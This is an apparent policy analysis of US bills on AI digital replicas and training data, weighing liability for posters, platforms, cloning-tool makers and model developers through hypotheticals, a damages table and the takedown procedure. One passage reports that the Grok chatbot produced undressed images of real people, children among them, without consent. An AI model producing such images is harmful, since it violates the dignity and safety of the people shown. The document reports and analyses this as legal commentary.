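Suppose a 16-year-old boy uses an app to turn a photograph of a girl in his class into a realistic sexual video, and posts it publicly. The video is a digital replica because she is identifiable and the events never happened. She would have a claim even if she were not famous and had lost no money, and even if the boy had no commercial purpose, which addresses Dean's question about Swift. Her parents could sue on her behalf. The boy would have difficulty arguing that she had agreed, because a license from a minor needs a signature and a court's approval.

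The girl's claim would be less certain if the boy had sent the video to one friend, since the bill is aimed at public distribution. If he had kept it on his phone, she would have no claim under this bill. The exception for sexual material also uses the definition in federal child pornography law, which covers sexual acts and lascivious displays of the genitals but not every nude image. For a topless fake, the boy could try to argue satire, presumably without success. This is Dean's strongest case, but consent and dignity are enough to support it, and a property right that the girl could license for ten years as an adult adds nothing.

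The property side matters much more for a young singer who licenses a voice clone to a label. If she signs at 17, a court must approve the license, and it ends when she turns 18. If she signs an exclusive license at 19, it can last ten years, until she is 29, and she doesn't need a lawyer to sign it. During that time the label could release songs she dislikes, as long as they fit the description in the contract. If a union agreement on digital replicas governs the license, its terms replace the ten-year limit, which could help or hurt her.

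At 29 she could refuse to renew, but the songs the label had already made could stay on sale under the old license and compete with her new ones. If the contract allowed it, the label might also stockpile recordings in the final year and release them later. She would still be much better off than under the 2024 bill, which would have let her sell her voice forever. But her consent at 19 could shape what the public hears in her voice for the rest of her career.

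Suppose a blogger makes a realistic video in which a mayor declares the city's potholes a protected wetland. The video is a digital replica, and the mayor has the same right as anyone else. The exclusion for satire should protect the blogger, and unlike the exclusion for documentaries, it does not depend on whether some viewers believe the video. If the video instead shows the mayor accepting a bribe, with no sign that it is a joke, the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The bill would not cover a crude cartoon, because it would not be realistic enough.

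Proving that the satire was bona fide would be expensive for the blogger, who could win and still recover legal fees only if the court found that the mayor had sued in bad faith. The mayor would only need to win to recover them. The mayor could also send the platform a removal notice instead of suing, and the platform would have good reason to act on it long before a judge ruled on the satire.

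## Who should answer for abuse: users, platforms and AI developers

Someone harmed by a digital replica might blame the person who posted it, the platform that hosts it, the company that offers the cloning tool, or the developer of a general-purpose AI model. Dean seldom separates the four in her statements on these bills. She says the NO FAKES Act will "empower victims" and that Congress must support innovation, but she doesn't explain how she would divide the blame. The bills are much more specific, and their biggest change between 2024 and 2026 favors the companies that make cloning tools.

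The minimum damages below come from the AGORA archive's copy of the No AI FRAUD Act and the NO FAKES text that the U.S. Senate committee reported in June 2026. Under both bills, injured people could instead claim their actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that total were higher.

| Defendant | No AI FRAUD Act, January 2024 | NO FAKES Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual who publishes a replica | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per work |
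| Platform that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $5,000 per violation | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that did not | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Company offering a covered cloning tool | $50,000 per violation | $25,000 per product |
| Individual offering a covered cloning tool | $50,000 per violation | $5,000 per product |

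### The person who posts the replica

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban on "knowingly publishing" nonconsensual intimate images took effect as soon as the act became law in May 2025, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The NO FAKES Act would add a civil claim against people who publish unauthorized replicas, sexual or not. They would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. A student who reposted a fake video thinking it was real would not be liable, provided they took it down promptly after learning it was fake.

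Many posters are anonymous, so the bill would let the person depicted ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the poster. The person would have to swear that they wanted the information only to protect their rights under the bill, and no judge would need to review the request first. A student could use the subpoena to identify classmates who posted from a fake account, but a mayor could also use it to identify a blogger who made fun of him in a video, before any court had considered whether the video was satire.

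A teenager could owe heavy damages. Klein pointed out in January 2024 that students who make fake sexual images could owe thousands of dollars under the first bill. Under the 2026 text, a boy who posts one video of a girl would owe at least $5,000, plus her legal fees if she wins, which could easily exceed that amount. The Lancaster students made more than 300 images. If they had posted all of them publicly and a court had counted each image as a separate work, the minimum would have been $1.5 million. The bill does not let a judge reduce the minimum for a defendant who is 14 or has no money, and it leaves open whether the parents must pay.

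A fixed minimum of damages makes sense because a high school student has no lost earnings to prove and might otherwise win her case and receive almost nothing. But Congress could keep most of that benefit while letting judges lower the sum when the defendant is a minor. Dean does not discuss damages against children in her releases, although much of her case concerns what happens in schools.

### Platforms and the 48-hour rule

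Dean has been more direct about platforms. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove a nonconsensual intimate image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request. According to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, the rule applies to most sites, apps and other services where people can post their own material, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088. That money goes to the government, and victims cannot sue the platform under the Act, so they depend on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce it.

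On May 19, 2026, the day the rule took effect, Dean, Salazar, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote to the FTC. They asked for a briefing on how the agency would handle complaints, what resources it had for investigating platforms and bringing cases, what compliance problems it was seeing, and whether it needed more money or authority. Dean's office said the four were urging the agency to hold tech companies accountable. Although the letter is a joint text, it shows that Dean was still following the law when the rule took effect.

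The FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignored a valid removal request or that offer no way to make one. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said they appeared to have no removal process. The Act has no rule against offering such a tool, so the agency had to treat the companies as platforms. In its template for the letters, the FTC states that they are not a "formal determination" that anyone broke the law.

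In June, the Department of Justice announced that it had seized domain names used to publish fake nudes of famous women. It had also shared evidence with the French authorities, who made an arrest in Nice. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the Act gave the department the tools it needed. In September, the FTC published a consumer alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for people whose removal requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours.

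The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act so far. The warning letters and seizures involved businesses built around fake nudes, which are the easiest targets. They provide little evidence of whether an ordinary social network removes a student's picture in time. The FTC would need to publish figures on complaints and response times to show that.

### Notice and takedown under the NO FAKES Act

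The NO FAKES Act would apply a removal procedure to replicas of every kind, with no fixed number of hours:

1. The platform registers an agent with the Copyright Office to receive notices.
2. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the replica and its location. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion, such as the one for satire, applies.
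3. The platform removes the replica "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides.
4. A platform that mainly hosts user uploads also removes later uploads that match the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular piece of material.
5. The person who posted the replica can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and explaining why. They must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give their address and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
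6. The platform may then restore the material after waiting at least 14 days. If the other side sues, the material must come down again or stay down.

A platform that follows the steps gets a safe harbor, meaning it is not liable for the replica. According to the sponsors' summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, platforms would be liable if they have "knowledge" that a replica was unauthorized. But for most platforms, the bill's test is whether they received a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. A notice is only an allegation, so a platform that doesn't know whether it is true could have to choose between removing a video and risking damages.

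The sponsors added the counter-notice in May 2026 to protect free speech. It is an improvement, but the procedure still favors the person who complains. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, from the adult industry's trade group, objects that the counter-notice must be notarized, while copyright law accepts an electronic signature. The NO FAKES Act would accept an electronic signature on the original complaint. An anonymous satirist would have to find a notary and reveal their name and address to the person they had mocked. Even then, the platform could decline to restore the video, and a joke about an election could be out of date after two weeks offline.

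The bill tries to discourage false complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exclusions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. This should make the mayor's lawyer hesitate to call an obvious parody unauthorized. But the same penalty applies to counter-notices, so a blogger who sent a careless one could owe five times as much for the counter-notice as for posting the replica.

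Critics also say the bill would make platforms monitor their users. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) claims in a subheading that they would have to monitor all AI-generated likeness content. That is wrong, because the bill doesn't require platforms to look for replicas beyond the fingerprint matching. Matching is still a form of monitoring, though, since a platform has to check new uploads against those it has removed. A fingerprint also can't show why someone posted a clip, so a person who uploads the same fake again to debunk it could lose their post too. YouTube and TikTok, which have both endorsed the bill, can afford such systems more easily than a small forum can.

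### What ignoring a notice would cost

Suppose a platform receives a valid notice about a cloned song and leaves the song up. If it has otherwise made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, the minimum is $25,000, whether the site has 100 copies or 200. If it has made no such effort, the minimum is $5,000 per copy, up to a cap of $750,000, which it would reach at 150 copies. One hundred copies would therefore come to $500,000, and 200 would come to $750,000.

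The difference could be larger still, because the bill also counts each unauthorized display and transmission. If courts treat every view as a display, a single upload with 150 views would reach the cap. However, a careless platform with only four countable copies or displays would owe $20,000, less than the minimum for a careful one. This is probably a drafting accident and would seldom matter.

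The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, calls damages of up to $750,000 "far in excess of plausible actual harms". That is surely true of a cloned song that 150 people heard, but much less obvious for a realistic sexual video that spreads across a platform after the victim has reported it. Only platforms that haven't made a good-faith effort to comply could owe that much, so most large companies could avoid it by registering an agent and answering notices.

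Platforms would still have an incentive to remove too much. Taking down a doubtful video costs a platform almost nothing, while leaving it up risks $25,000, and more if a court decides that the refusal showed a lack of good faith. The bill reduces this risk by limiting a registered platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. But that protection doesn't cover a platform that knows a video is a replica and reasonably believes it is satire. Extending the protection to platforms that reasonably believe one of the bill's exclusions applies would be a simple way to reduce excessive removal, and would fit Dean's stated wish to protect parody.

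### Companies that offer cloning tools

The No AI FRAUD Act was toughest on any "personalized cloning service", a tool whose "primary purpose or function" was to produce replicas of "particular, identified individuals". A company that offered one to the public without the consent of the people affected would have owed at least $50,000 per violation, ten times the minimum for publishing a replica. Unlike the clause on publishing, this one did not require the company to know that consent was missing. The higher minimum made some sense, because one tool can produce thousands of fakes.

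By April 2025 the sponsors had dropped that term in favor of a covered "product or service", which appears in that year's text from the U.S. Congress. Under the 2026 text, a tool is covered if it meets any one of three tests:

- its primary design is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorization;
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from that;
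- its maker, or someone working with its maker, markets it for that purpose.

The company must also know that its product fits this description, or deliberately avoid knowing. If the product isn't covered, the company is not liable for the replicas its customers publish.

An app advertised as a way to make Taylor Swift sing anything without her permission would meet the test. An app that clones any voice the user uploads probably would not, as long as it has real lawful uses, such as narrating audiobooks, and the company doesn't promote the unlawful ones. A hobbyist who publishes a voice model of one singer might be covered, but the minimum would be $5,000 instead of $50,000.

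The narrower test protects useful software, but it would also excuse companies that take very little care. In 2025 Consumer Reports reviewed six free or cheap voice-cloning services and told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that many lacked basic precautions, such as making the user read out a consent script or collecting information that identified the customer. The sample was small, some services may have improved since, and the review didn't measure how often people misused them. But these safeguards are cheap, and the NO FAKES Act would not require any of them. A service could let customers clone a stranger's voice from a short recording and still fall outside the definition.

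"Nudify" apps are another uncertain case. They work on a photograph of anyone, so if a boy posted a fake nude of a girl made with one, a court would have to decide whether she was a "specifically identified individual" whom the app was designed to copy. If not, the bill would give her a claim against the boy but none against the company that made the app.

It also seems strange that the maker of a covered tool could start with lower damages than an app store. A website whose main business is offering such tools does not count as an online service, which rightly denies it the safe harbor. But this also puts it in the $25,000 category, while an app store that registered an agent and then ignored a notice about the same tool could owe $750,000. A court could add punitive damages against the website if it acted willfully.

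### Developers of general-purpose models

General-purpose models can also produce abusive images. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing images of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed, without their consent. Musk said that people who used it this way would "suffer consequences". Some of those depicted sued xAI, and xAI in turn sued a user. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) cover the dispute on the blog Techdirt.

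The NO FAKES Act would mostly protect the developer in this case. Grok has many other uses, so it would probably not be a covered product unless a plaintiff could show that xAI had marketed it for making unauthorized replicas of identified people. The user who published an image could be liable, and so could the social network X if it kept the image up after a valid notice.

A broader rule would have its own problems. Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) thinks such apps deserve public contempt but the law is "ridiculously overbroad". A ban on any tool that can make a harmful image could cover ordinary photo editors. Requiring services that specialize in voice cloning to check for consent would be a much smaller step. Dean's promise to support "technological innovation" does not explain why the bill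 leaves it out.

### How the TRAIN Act would work

Dean asks more of AI developers in the TRAIN Act, which concerns copyrighted works, not likenesses. In her office's January 2026 release, she appeals to the dignity of artists, but her practical argument is that creators have "no path" to know whether developers have used their work. This is slightly too strong, because a copyright owner can sue and demand the records in court. But suing is expensive, and it is hard to start a case without some evidence.

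U.S. Congress' *TRAIN Act* (2025), a bill, would give copyright owners a shortcut to AI developers' training records. Suppose a songwriter notices that an AI model keeps producing lines close to hers. If she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained the model on at least one of her songs, she could file a proposed subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court. She would also have to swear that she holds this belief, wants the records to find out whether it is true, and will use them only to protect her rights. If the paperwork is in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena.

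The developer must then quickly hand over copies of her works that it used, or records that identify them with certainty. She can't ask about anyone else's songs, and she can't share what she receives without permission. If the developer doesn't comply, a court will presume that it copied her work unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, which copyright law permits.

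Jiaxin Chen writes in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that developers would bear the burden of keeping complete, traceable records of their training data. Chen also worries about trade secrets and about subpoenas that no judge reviews beforehand. The bill does not require developers to keep records, but those without them would find it hard to comply or to rebut the presumption, so the practical effect could be similar. The trade secret problem is smaller when each owner sees only their own works, though thousands of owners could file at once.

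A judge could punish a request made in bad faith, but a requester would need only an honest, subjective belief, so a songwriter could ask every major developer about her whole catalog with very little evidence. Such requests would burden small companies, which the bill does not exempt. It excludes noncommercial end users, but a startup that retrains someone else's model could count as a developer.

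The TRAIN Act would also leave out some of the people Dean most wants to help. If a developer used a recording to train a model to copy a session singer's voice, the record label that owns the recording could make a request under the Act, but a singer who took a flat fee and owns no copyright in the recording could not.
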